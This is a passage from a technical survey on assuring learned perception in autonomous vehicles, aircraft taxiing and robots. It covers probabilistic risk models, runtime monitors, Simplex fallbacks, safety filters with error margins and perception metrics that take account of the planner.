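When an aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, these rates make the controller go straight with probability 66.0%, turn right with probability 29.4% and turn left with probability 4.5%, if errors in distance and heading are independent. A right turn takes the aircraft to the position where 25.7% of estimates break the contract, and the model counts the state after such an estimate as unsafe. The probability of reaching an unsafe state this way is 0.294 × 0.257, or 7.6%. The matching path on the left adds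 only 0.1 percentage points, because TaxiNet rarely classifies "straight" as "right" and usually classifies a left heading correctly.

Nearly all the risk in these two steps therefore comes from errors in one direction. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* gives TaxiNet's average errors as 1.185 m and 7.86°, but these averages don't reveal this. The total of 7.7% is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because a single turn in this model moves the aircraft a third of the way across the permitted range.

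Engineers can also calculate how much a change to perception would reduce system risk. Pasareanu describes a comparison of TaxiNet with and without a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The check accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images, or 82.1%, and the researchers built a new confusion matrix from those. They kept the controller and the aircraft model the same, so any change in the calculated risk came from the check. They report that the check made the system safer.

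### Joining short stretches of operation

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in its images. When Watson and colleagues divided TaxiNet's images by brightness, its heading estimates fell in the correct interval for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. The kind of error also changed with brightness. In dark images of an aircraft near the centre line and pointing straight, TaxiNet estimated the position correctly 499 times, but 621 times it estimated that the aircraft pointed left.

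They therefore built a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario in their method is one condition that lasts for a fixed time, such as 20 steps of bright light. They summarise it with a matrix $A$ and a list $b$. The matrix contains the probability of getting from each safe starting state to each safe final state, and the list contains the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each start. Two scenarios in succession then have the summary

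$$(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2).$$

In their small example, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2 during one scenario. Otherwise it ends in state 1 (probability 0.6) or state 2 (0.2). From state 2, the failure probability is 0.1. Over two such scenarios, the total is

$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

The TaxiNet calculation used five distance intervals and three headings. The table gives the calculated probability that the aircraft leaves the permitted range in each of two 20-step scenarios. The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the named position, and the calculation assumes the worst starting distribution that this allows.

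| Light in the two scenarios | Starts near the centre line, pointing straight | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

With a single matrix, engineers would conclude that the aircraft is about ten times as dangerous in bright light as the separate calculation indicates, and they would underestimate the risk in the dark by nearly half. The single matrix treats the light as if it could change at random at each step, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark for a while.

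Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car that steers by lidar. When the car usually started in a good position, four straight sections in a row produced no failures, while the failure rates were 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept this car on a clockwise track but should improve it before using it on an anticlockwise one.

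Engineers often don't know in which order the conditions will occur. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions from which every scenario fails with probability of at most $\epsilon$. The aircraft or car must also be back in that set at the end of each scenario if it hasn't failed. After $k$ scenarios in any order, the failure probability is then at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

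If the light is always bright and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the bound is 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest reported $\epsilon$ for TaxiNet is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. The bound is a safe upper limit within the model, but it is too high to be useful for running TaxiNet at night.

The method is fast. An ordinary laptop took 80 seconds to summarise all the TaxiNet scenarios and could then combine them almost instantly, whereas calculating a sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly in PRISM took 482 seconds. Watson and colleagues advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because both systems are highly simplified.

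### A car at a crosswalk

Caltech's *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* uses the same approach for a car that drives towards a crosswalk. If a pedestrian is waiting there, the car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop earlier. The chapter states these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. In a slightly simplified form, the rule for a waiting pedestrian is

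$$\Box\,(\text{pedestrian} \wedge x = C_{k-1} \Rightarrow v = 0).$$

The box means "always", $x$ is the car's cell, $C_{k-1}$ is the last cell before the crosswalk, and $v$ is the car's speed. A model checker calculates the probability that a run of the Markov chain satisfies the whole requirement.

The highest pedestrian recall isn't always best for meeting this requirement. A detector tuned for higher recall usually reports more pedestrians who aren't there. The car then stops at an empty crosswalk, which also breaks the requirement.

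The error rates come from running a detector called PointPillars on 6,019 lidar scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each 10 m band of distance has its own confusion matrix, so the error rates can change as the car approaches. PointPillars found 90% of vehicles and other obstacles within 10 m, but only 69% of those between 31 and 40 m away. For pedestrians, the figures were 64% and 60%.

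How engineers count these detections also affects the calculated risk. If three pedestrians stand together, a planner needs only one of them to be detected. The chapter therefore tries a matrix that records whether each distance band contains a pedestrian, another obstacle, both or neither. In bands within 10 m that contained only pedestrians, PointPillars was correct in 72% of cases. But a band counts as correct if the detector finds a pedestrian behind the car, even if it misses another one in front. Dividing each band into patches about as wide as a car lowered the figure to 65%.

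For the car with a pedestrian ahead, the calculated probability of meeting the requirement was highest with the matrix without patches, lower with the patches, and lowest when every object was counted separately. All three calculations used the same detector and the same scans, so anyone who quotes such a probability should also state how the detections were counted.

The calculated probabilities were far below the 99.9999% or more that engineers often expect of safety-critical systems. The chapter attributes this partly to using only lidar and partly to not having a tracker. Without a tracker, the modelled car reacts to every missed detection as if the pedestrian had vanished. In a test with artificial matrices, the probability came close to 1 once the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

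The calculation can also start with a target for the car and work out how well its detector must perform. In one example, the car must respond correctly to a pedestrian with probability at least $0.99(1-0.1d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. With the chapter's controller, the detector must then recognise at least a fraction $1.02-0.063d$ of pedestrians, which is 96% at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5.

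### The same error rate on different roads

The crosswalk example covers a single encounter. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of an accident over months or years of driving. Their model has eight states, one for each combination of location (at an intersection or between intersections), speed (faster or slower than 15 m/s) and whether the car has to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states.

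The modelled car's perception module has a fixed probability of missing any hazard the car meets. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious and a slower one as minor. When the miss probability was 0.1% in all hazardous states and the planner never failed on its own, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours was 0.1% for serious accidents and 0.12% for minor ones. Reducing the miss probability to 0.01% made both accident probabilities about ten times smaller.

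Popov and colleagues then allowed perception to fail in only one hazardous state at a time. At high speed, the same miss probability caused more accidents between intersections than at them, while at low speed it caused more at intersections. They conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

A likely reason is exposure, since fast cars in the recordings began to brake 3,513 times between intersections and 45 times within one. A detector with the same error rate in both places would miss far more hazards between intersections. The ranking could change for a robotaxi that spends most of its time in a city centre, even with the same software.

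Popov and colleagues also gave the car perfect perception and a planner that sometimes fails. At a planner failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour in hazardous states, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours was above 3%, compared with about 0.2% for the worst perception setting. They conclude that safety depends mainly on the planner.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The two inputs measure different things, a probability per hazard and a rate per hour, and neither comes from a real car. The perception study also assumes that the car eventually detects every overlooked hazard without crashing first. On average, detection comes between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds late, and in Tempe, a delay of one second was enough to make the collision unavoidable. A car that meets many hazards an hour and overlooks one in a thousand will overlook dozens or hundreds in 9,100 hours. For the accident probability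 to stay near 0.2%, almost none of these misses can lead to a crash.

Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often a late detection leads to an accident, so they varied this rate and others. This is a sensible use of such a model because developers can find out which unknown rates matter most before they spend money on measuring them.

### A controller designed for missed detections

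Engineers can also use an error model to design a planner or controller that copes with the errors, as Yan and colleagues did for adaptive cruise control. In their model, the perception module switches at random between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead, and normally distributed noise affects the measurements throughout. During a miss, the controller has no distance measurement but still has a rough estimate of the relative speed.

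Switching between detection and misses follows a continuous-time Markov chain. At the lower of two miss rates, detection lasts 2 s on average and a miss lasts 0.25 s, so the vehicle's perception is in a miss 11% of the time. If there is a miss now, the chance of a miss 0.1 s later is about 68%. Misses in this model therefore come in runs, unlike in the two-planner example.

The controller uses different settings for the two situations. When perception detects the vehicle ahead, it responds to errors in both distance and speed. When perception misses the vehicle, it responds to speed alone and does so more strongly. Yan and colleagues prove that, under this error model,

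$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top x] \le M$$

in the long run, where $x$ contains the deviations from the desired distance and speed and $M$ is a finite number. The deviation may grow during a miss, but on average the controller makes up for it afterwards.

The new controller was compared with a rule-based controller, a common model of human car-following and a learning-based controller, and each was run 500 times. All four followed a vehicle that drove at constant speed. In the hardest test, the vehicle ahead kept speeding up and slowing down, and perception missed it 43% of the time. Only the new controller kept following it reliably. The others lost control of their distance from it, and there were collisions within the first few seconds.

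The comparison somewhat favours the new controller, because only its designers knew the error model in advance. They acknowledge that real error rates change with weather, traffic and light, and that their model leaves out constant bias, such as distance estimates that are always 10% too long. The guarantee also concerns an average over many runs, so a controller can satisfy it and still hit the vehicle ahead in a few of them.

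### What the calculation takes on trust

Risk calculation is attractive because it needs little data. In the example with two planners, a few hundred images would be enough to show that the detector finds about 90% of pedestrians. An engineer could then calculate the 99.9% figure from that rate, whereas direct tests could support it only after about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The calculation is correct only if the frames are independent, as the example assumes. If the detector instead either finds a given pedestrian in all three frames or misses her in all three, both planners succeed with probability 0.9. The first planner then fails 100 times as often as calculated, while the second does slightly better than calculated.

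Other independence assumptions are easier to overlook. The TaxiNet calculation with separate matrices multiplies the probabilities of distance and heading errors, although darkness could cause both at once. Watson and colleagues avoid this assumption by counting the two errors together. When the crosswalk model in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* counts several objects separately, it treats their detections as independent, although one parked van can hide them all. The model also assumes that nothing at the crosswalk moves and that the detector always locates objects correctly.

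The cells are another approximation. Watson and colleagues assume that, in a given kind of light, TaxiNet has the same error probabilities everywhere within a cell. Aircraft 1.7 m and 4.7 m from the centre line belong to the same cell, so the model does not distinguish between them.

The calculation also magnifies the uncertainty from small samples. If a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. For the planner that needs one detection in three independent frames, the failure probability is then between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 190. Pasareanu's group uses a program to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the safety of the whole system. The interval accounts for limited data but not for a wrong model or unfamiliar conditions.

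Pasareanu answers the objection that the images may not be representative by saying that the system should be safe at least in the average case they describe. This makes the calculation more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If TaxiNet leaves the permitted range in more than half of the calculated runs in the dark, engineers have good reason to keep the aircraft off dark taxiways, even if the exact figure is wrong. A calculated failure rate of one in a million would need much stronger evidence, because a small dependence between errors could make the true rate many times higher.

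## The case for checks and fallbacks while the robot runs

Contracts, simulations and risk calculations all depend on images or scenarios gathered before the robot is deployed. Engineers who favour runtime checking doubt that any such collection can cover everything a perception module will output over years of use. They want software on the robot to check outputs as they arrive and switch to a simpler, safer behaviour when a check fails.

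The robot has no access to the true state of the world, but it can still often detect a bad output. When Alice braked at the intersection, all the waiting cars disappeared from its data at once, which a short program could have flagged as implausible. The table lists four kinds of check, which designers often combine.

| Mechanism | Input | Decision rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Perception's object lists | Do the lists satisfy the planner's assumptions? | Repair the data, slow down or stop |
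| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Raw sensor data | Do the data differ too much from the training data? | Widen the margins or hand over to a fallback |
| Simplex | The robot's state and a simple, verified check | Could the fallback still prevent a collision one step later? | Switch to the fallback |
| Safety filter | The planner's command, the estimated state and a bound on its error | Is the command safe for every error within the bound? | Change the command as little as possible |

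### Monitors for the planner's assumptions

A monitor can test any assumption that refers only to data on board. A range check rejects values outside set limits, such as a pedestrian's speed of 9 m/s. A consistency check compares each object list with earlier ones, and a plausibility check tests whether the differences are physically possible. A parked van can't vanish in 0.1 s, so if it drops out of the list, the monitor can put it back and slow the car down.

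A monitor could easily catch the changing labels in the braking example. It could command braking as soon as a track in the same place resets for the second time, which happens after 0.8 s. The car is then 28 m from the pedestrian and needs 23.25 m to stop, so it stops 4.75 m short of the pedestrian.

Smooth errors, such as distances that are all 20% too long, pass all three checks because nothing jumps or vanishes.

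*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, monitors contracts in the CARLA simulator to identify which module was responsible for a crash. InterFuser, a published driving network, drove a car on a three-lane highway with two other cars. The perception contract required perception to place each car in the correct lane and estimate its distance to within 2 m. The control contract required braking whenever perception's estimates put a car ahead within the braking distance plus 1 m. A model checker confirmed that the crashes studied cannot happen if both contracts and certain assumptions about the surroundings hold.

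The car crashed in 62 of 288 simulated runs. In the dangerous period just before the crash, perception violated its contract in 58 cases and control violated its contract in 52, so better perception alone would not have made this car safe. The software often did not brake even when, by its own estimates, it should have.

Only part of this monitoring could run on a real car. The perception contract compares estimates with true positions, which only the simulator provides. The control contract needs little more than the estimates and the car's own speed, so the car could in principle check it.

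The study also suggests that such a monitor would often raise an alarm when there is no crash to prevent. Perception broke its contract at some point in 169 runs, and at least 107 of them ended without a crash. The alarms would also have come late. The car still had its full braking distance at some moment in the final dangerous stretch in only one of the 62 crashes. This is partly because of the 1 m threshold, a distance that a car at 15 m/s covers in 0.07 s.

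### The latest moment to switch

In Simplex, an older idea from control engineering, a complex controller normally drives the robot while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the robot in a state that the simple one can't recover from.

Suppose perception fails when an obstacle is $d$ metres ahead of a car that travels at speed $v$. The fallback brakes at $a$ after the brakes have taken $t_b$ seconds to respond. If the switch comes $t$ seconds after the failure, the car has $d - vt$ metres left and needs $vt_b + v^2/2a$. It therefore stops in time only if

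$$t \le \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a} - t_b.$$

In the braking example, where the car is 40 m from the pedestrian and travels at 15 m/s, the limit is 1.12 s. That is enough for a monitor that waits for three bad frames in a row at ten frames a second. At 20 m/s, the limit is 0.03 s, which is less than the time between two frames, so no monitor of this kind can help.

The complex controller may also accelerate before the next check, so a careful decision rule allows for the worst case over one more step. If the car at 15 m/s could accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 s, it would cover 1.5 m in that step and then need 24.1 m to stop, so the fallback must take over at about 25.6 m.

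This rule depends on an accurate distance. If perception overstates distances by 20%, the reported 25.6 m is really 21.3 m, and a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h, even though the fallback works exactly as its engineers verified. To prevent this, the engineers need either a second source for the distance or a margin that covers the error.

### A second detector that engineers can analyse

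In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) left the driving system Apollo in control and added a simple detector, Depth Clustering, as a second source of obstacle detections. It treats lidar points as part of an obstacle when they rise from the ground more steeply than a set angle. It uses no neural network, so Bansal and colleagues could calculate from the geometry of the laser beams how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. The detector doesn't classify objects, because a car doesn't need to identify an obstacle to brake for it.

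The decision rule runs whenever either list of objects changes:

1. For each obstacle from the simple detector, check whether Apollo's object list covers it.
2. If it doesn't, check whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If they could, brake. Otherwise leave Apollo in control.

The calculated detection range then gives a speed limit. If $D$ is the distance available for stopping, $a$ the braking and $L$ the delay, the car needs $vL + v^2/2a \le D$, so

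$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

Bansal and colleagues prove that below this speed the car avoids every stationary obstacle of the required height that Apollo misses, as long as the conditions of the lidar model hold. They calculate a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for the back of a sedan, assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. That delay is optimistic, because the slowest runs of their two safety programs add up to 0.048 s and real brakes take time to respond. With a total delay of 0.31 s, the limit falls to 15.6 m/s.

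The design was tested in 2,400 simulated runs with a vehicle in the car's path, and some runs included artificial missed detections. Below the speed limit, the outcomes with missed detections matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, there were more collisions.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were not too close for the lidar geometry. An automatic comparison left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to oversized or misplaced label boxes and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but the designers judged the possible misses themselves, and many of the 7,565 entries are the same objects in successive frames.

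The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those that move away, and the only response is braking. If Apollo detects a deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if Apollo then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues include the Tempe crash in their survey of failures to detect obstacles, but Uber's software did detect the woman, so a rule that only checks whether the list of detected obstacles covers an obstacle would probably not have braked for her.

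### Safety filters with a margin for perception error

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and changes a command only when the command would be unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the warehouse robot, $h$ could be the distance to the worker minus 0.40 m. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it shrink.

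An ordinary filter treats the estimated state as true. Dean and colleagues introduced a measurement-robust version in 2021, which Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, state as

$$\sup_u \left\{ L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - \big(a(y) + b(y)\lVert u \rVert\big) \right\} \ge -\kappa(h(\hat x)).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $y$ is the sensor data, $\hat x$ the state that perception estimates from them, and $u$ the command.
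- $L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes without any command, and $L_g h\,u$ is the change that the command adds.
- $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$, which sets how fast $h$ may shrink.
- $a(y)$ and $b(y)$ form the margin for perception error. The second part grows with the size of the command.
- $\sup_u$ is the highest value that any command can achieve. The filter needs a command that satisfies the inequality.

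If the estimate is never more than $\epsilon(y)$ from the true state, the robot stays safe with $a = \epsilon(K_f + K_\kappa)$ and $b = \epsilon K_g$. The constants $K_f$, $K_\kappa$ and $K_g$ bound how fast $L_f h$, $\kappa(h)$ and $L_g h$ can change with the state.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at speed $u$ towards a worker who stands still at an estimated distance $\hat d$, and $h$ may shrink each second by at most its current value. Only $K_\kappa$ matters here, and it equals 1. The inequality becomes

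$$u \le \hat d - 0.40 - \epsilon.$$

When the reported distance is 2 m and could be off by 0.30 m, the robot is allowed to drive at 1.3 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. It stops at a reported 0.70 m, where the true distance is at least 0.40 m.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a suitable $h$ for such filters may be difficult or impossible to find as the state estimation error grows. Other filters look for one command that is safe for every state the robot could be in. If an obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no single turn is safe in both cases, so the robot hesitates in front of it.

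Their own filter uses the worst case for the part of the inequality that doesn't depend on the command, but relies on the estimate for the part that does. Once it has chosen a command, it can check whether that command is safe for all possible states. They also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee.

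In 1,000 simulated drone flights at a fairly high error level, the drone broke a safety limit in 17.7% of runs with an ordinary filter, in 3.8% to 15.7% with three existing filters that had error margins, and in none with either new filter. Rober and colleagues then tested the learned new filter on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary filter and in all 10 with the new one.

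Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Rober and colleagues had also measured the robot's drift beforehand and chosen an error bound that covered both the drift and the error they added, an advantage few robots have in practical use.

### When the sensor data look unfamiliar

An error bound from familiar images may be far too small for unfamiliar ones. One way to detect unfamiliar data is to train several copies of a network from different random starting points. Their estimates usually agree on data like those in training and diverge on other data. A method called SCOD takes less computation and needs only one network. It stores a summary of how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters on the training data, and gives a high score to an input that doesn't fit this summary.

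Some designs switch to a fallback when the score is high, but Yun and Azizan object that the switch can come too late. They instead use the score to set the filter's error margin. On familiar data, they remove inputs with unusual scores and find the largest ratio of actual error to score among the rest. While the robot runs, they multiply this ratio by the current score to get the margin.

A test of the idea used a simulated model car with a lidar. The car's perception network was trained on small round obstacles and then tested on large squares, triangles and stars. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

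| Obstacles and error margin | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar, no margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Unfamiliar, margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar, margin from several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The group of networks was slightly better than SCOD at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but it left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs because its score rose so sharply that the margin blocked the car's path.

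With SCOD, the car avoided every collision in 1,000 runs, but the theory's safety guarantee doesn't explain this result. The margin covered the true error in distance only about 21% of the time, so the condition for guaranteed safety usually wasn't met. The runs are good evidence that the car can avoid these obstacles, but they don't establish that the margin would be large enough elsewhere.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot relied on a camera in dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs when it used an ordinary filter, and in none when it used either of the two adaptive filters. It had no goal to reach, though, so a robot that stood still would also have passed.

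These detectors also can't flag errors on familiar data. For example, TaxiNet makes many mistakes on ordinary pictures of a taxiway.

### From an estimate back to the possible true states

A perception contract starts from the true state, but a running robot has only an estimate of it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore use an inverse perception contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value with high probability.

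Sun and colleagues landed a small drone on a pad marked with a printed pattern. The drone's camera lagged behind the system that measured the drone's position, so estimates of the pad's position were often wrong while the drone was moving. They recorded 5,000 measurements and trained a network to output an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The drone landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. Otherwise, it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again.

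In real flights, the drone landed safely in all 10 attempts, compared with one in 10 when it relied on its first estimate. The improvement is too large to be luck, and it didn't require a better camera or a new perception module.

The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. This figure is doubtful, because a single miss among the roughly 300 measurements that the paper mentions would be 0.33%. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's lag in four steps without retraining the network, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. An inverse contract therefore needs its own check that the perception module still behaves as it did during training.

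In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) correct the state estimate before the controller receives it. For each estimate, their network returns a set of many possible true states. The software picks the riskiest, for instance the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if it were true. They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

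The second condition suits braking, because a car that brakes early enough for an obstacle at 20 m also brakes early enough for one at 30 m. Steering is harder because if the car could be near either the left or the right edge of its lane, the two positions are equally risky but need opposite commands.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It was safe in all 54 when it used true positions. With the real perception networks, it failed in the 45 cases with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased completion time by 2.8% on average, compared with a car that used the true positions.

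The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to states outside the network's set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a drive of several hundred steps would include dozens of misses, so the proof probably didn't apply to many of the 33 successes either.

The results also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method and three with another. The third method was safe in every case, though it was tested on the same roads and in the same weather. Miao and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but it suggests that engineers have to test a correction together with the controller that will use it.

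### Blind spots that a monitor shares

A monitor adds little if it fails whenever perception fails. Suppose perception and a second detector each miss an obstacle in one of 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. If a tenth of perception's misses have a cause that also makes the second detector miss, such as dense fog, both miss about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

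Different algorithms can still fail together if they share inputs. A geometric detector avoids errors specific to neural networks, but it would have lost the same cars as Alice if it had read the same tilted lidars. Rushby's pair of processors has a similar weakness, because its checker compares their results and so misses inputs that mislead both in the same way.

Supporters of runtime checking reply that engineers can choose a monitor with different weaknesses, such as one that uses radar to check a camera. Bansal and colleagues leave combining sensors to future work, but they can calculate when their detector works, and therefore when it doesn't. In fog, for example, the lidar's range falls, and so does the speed limit, whereas nobody can calculate such a limit for the neural network.

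### Needless and dangerous stops

A car that checks its data ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly more than three times an hour. Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row, but waiting uses up the time it has to switch safely to its fallback, as Uber's one-second pause did in Tempe.

Stopping can also cause an accident. A car that halts on a freeway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Engineers therefore have to show that the fallback is safe wherever the robot may need it, as well as that the brakes work. The proof for *Perception Simplex* doesn't cover traffic behind the car.

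The usual reply is that a fallback can start gently. In the lidar study by Ganiuly and colleagues, slowing down was enough to prevent most of the highway collisions. The landing drone took another measurement, and the corrected cars in CARLA lost less than 3% of their time. A mild response causes little disruption when the alarm is false, so engineers can set the monitor to react earlier and reserve hard braking for when the remaining distance requires it. But slowing gently uses up some of that distance, so the car must still switch to hard braking before too little is left.

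## Whether a planner's needs can be written as a perception requirement

Contracts, monitors and safety filters all depend on a statement of what the planner needs from perception. Engineers can't test a module against a requirement like "detect every pedestrian" until they decide what it covers. A person on a poster doesn't count, and a person inside a parked bus probably doesn't either. Someone 300 m away makes no difference to a car at 30 km/h. No detector could meet a requirement that includes a child hidden behind a van, because the car's sensors can't detect her until she steps out.

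Even a careful list of such cases doesn't connect the requirement to the camera's images, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects, their relations and how they change over time. Testers can use labelled recordings to measure the perception module's error, but not to determine whether the planner can tolerate it.

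### One error in three situations

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s and perception reports the vehicle ahead 5 m too far away. One second later, perception corrects the distance. The planner always brakes just hard enough to avoid reaching the vehicle. If the car closes in at speed $\Delta v$ from a distance $R$, and the brakes respond after $t$ seconds, it has to brake at

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R-\Delta v\,t)}.$$

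The brakes take 0.3 s to respond to the first command. For simplicity, we assume they respond to the correction immediately. Braking rates in the table are in m/s².

| Vehicle ahead | True distance at the start | Braking needed at the start | Braking the planner chooses | Braking needed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 60 m | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Driving at 12 m/s | 25 m | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
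| Stationary | 25 m | 5.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

If the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s², the car in the last row hits the vehicle at about 11 km/h. The 5 m position error makes almost no difference in the other two rows, but a perception test would record the same error in all three.

The same calculation gives a requirement for perception. When a stationary vehicle is 25 m away, perception may overstate the distance by at most about 2.6 m for one second. At 60 m there is no limit, because the car could ignore the vehicle for the whole second and still stop in time.

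This planner's needs can be written down, but the permitted error depends on distance, closing speed, brakes and how long the error lasts. A planner that slows down earlier would permit larger errors. The learned perception contracts for lane keeping handle this variation by setting separate limits for each part of the lane. That is manageable with one car and one lane but much harder with a street full of people and vehicles.

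### Comparing two plans

Instead of writing limits by hand, engineers can run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the perceived ones, and compare the results. Philion and colleagues proposed a metric of this kind in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). It predicts the car's position up to four seconds ahead, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the car is at position $x$ at time $t$ if the planner has the true objects, and $q_t(x)$ the probability if it has the perceived ones. The metric adds up the differences:

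$$\sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}.$$

A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose a planner has only two possible positions at a single moment, before a crosswalk and beyond it. With the true objects, it stays before the crosswalk with probability 90%. If the detector misses a pedestrian at the crosswalk, that probability falls to 10% and the score is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car across the road, the probability falls to 88% and the score is 0.002. Recall would count one missed object in each case.

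Philion and colleagues also asked paid online workers to judge different detection outputs for the same scene. The workers agreed with the new metric significantly more often than with the usual metrics. This is decent evidence that the new metric ranks errors sensibly, but the workers' judgments don't measure how often a car would crash.

The score measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. If a falsely detected pedestrian makes the planner stop with probability 90% when it should have driven on with probability 90%, the score is again 1.76, even though a needless stop is usually much less harmful than driving through an occupied crosswalk.

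The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that engineers should compare only scores from the same planner, and should verify that planner before using the metric. A detector that misses only cyclists would get a perfect score if it were tested with a planner that ignores cyclists.

### Scoring an error by the manoeuvre it demands

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of a perception error. They leave the planner out of the calculation and score missed objects and false objects separately.

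For a missed object, they calculate the necessary braking $a_i$ in each frame $i$, much as in the formula above but also allowing for the other vehicle's acceleration. The score is the highest value while the object is missing from perception's output:

$$\text{MDR} = \max_i a_i.$$

MDR stands for maximum deceleration rate. For a false object, they multiply the time it lasts by the average braking it demands. With $N$ frames that are $T$ seconds apart, the false speed reduction is

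$$\text{FSR} = N\,T\,\bar a.$$

A third score is the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer past the object. If the car must move $\Delta y$ metres sideways in $T_e$ seconds, this acceleration is $2|\Delta y|/T_e^2$. Before any scoring, a filter removes objects that the car could not collide with inside five seconds, given moderate limits on how hard each can accelerate, brake and swerve.

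In one recording, a false object stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 s. It never required more than gentle braking (at most 1.6 m/s²), but its FSR added up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). In another recording, perception missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 s, with an MDR of 2.4 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three perception systems on the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2. These are the totals for cars in nuScenes.

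| System | False tracks | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed tracks | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
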